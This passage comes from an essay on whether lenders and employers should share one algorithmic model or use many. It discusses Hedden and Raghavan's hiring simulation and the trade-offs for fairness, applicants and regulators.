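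They also show that a shared model can keep most of the benefit of variety. They simulated a market with 1,000 job candidates, in which firms estimated each candidate's quality with some error. Firms that made separate estimates hired better people than firms that all relied on one equally accurate estimate. The best results came from a shared model that averaged all the separate estimates.

That result favours one global model only when people disagree about facts, because the simulation gives every candidate a true quality. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that a single objective ranking is an idealisation. If two lenders differ because one believes a short employment record should not count against anybody, there is no factual error for averaging their models to cancel.

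Several lenders with different models can preserve a disagreement about values, but applicants then need time to make several applications, and some credit checks can lower their scores. Hedden and Raghavan point out that in job markets with many different models, people who can submit more applications tend to do better, and those people are often wealthier. A regulator also has to inspect many models instead of one, which makes discrimination harder to find.

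Competition also does not guarantee that every view of fairness will be adopted by some lender. Banks will choose standards for their effect on profits more than for their support among applicants, so few will adopt one that costs them money, such as accepting more defaults to correct for unequal pay. The woman with the new job has a good chance of finding a lender who assesses her differently, because lending to people like her may well be profitable. Applicants whose claim rests on past injustice rather than on their likelihood of repaying may find that every lender refuses them.
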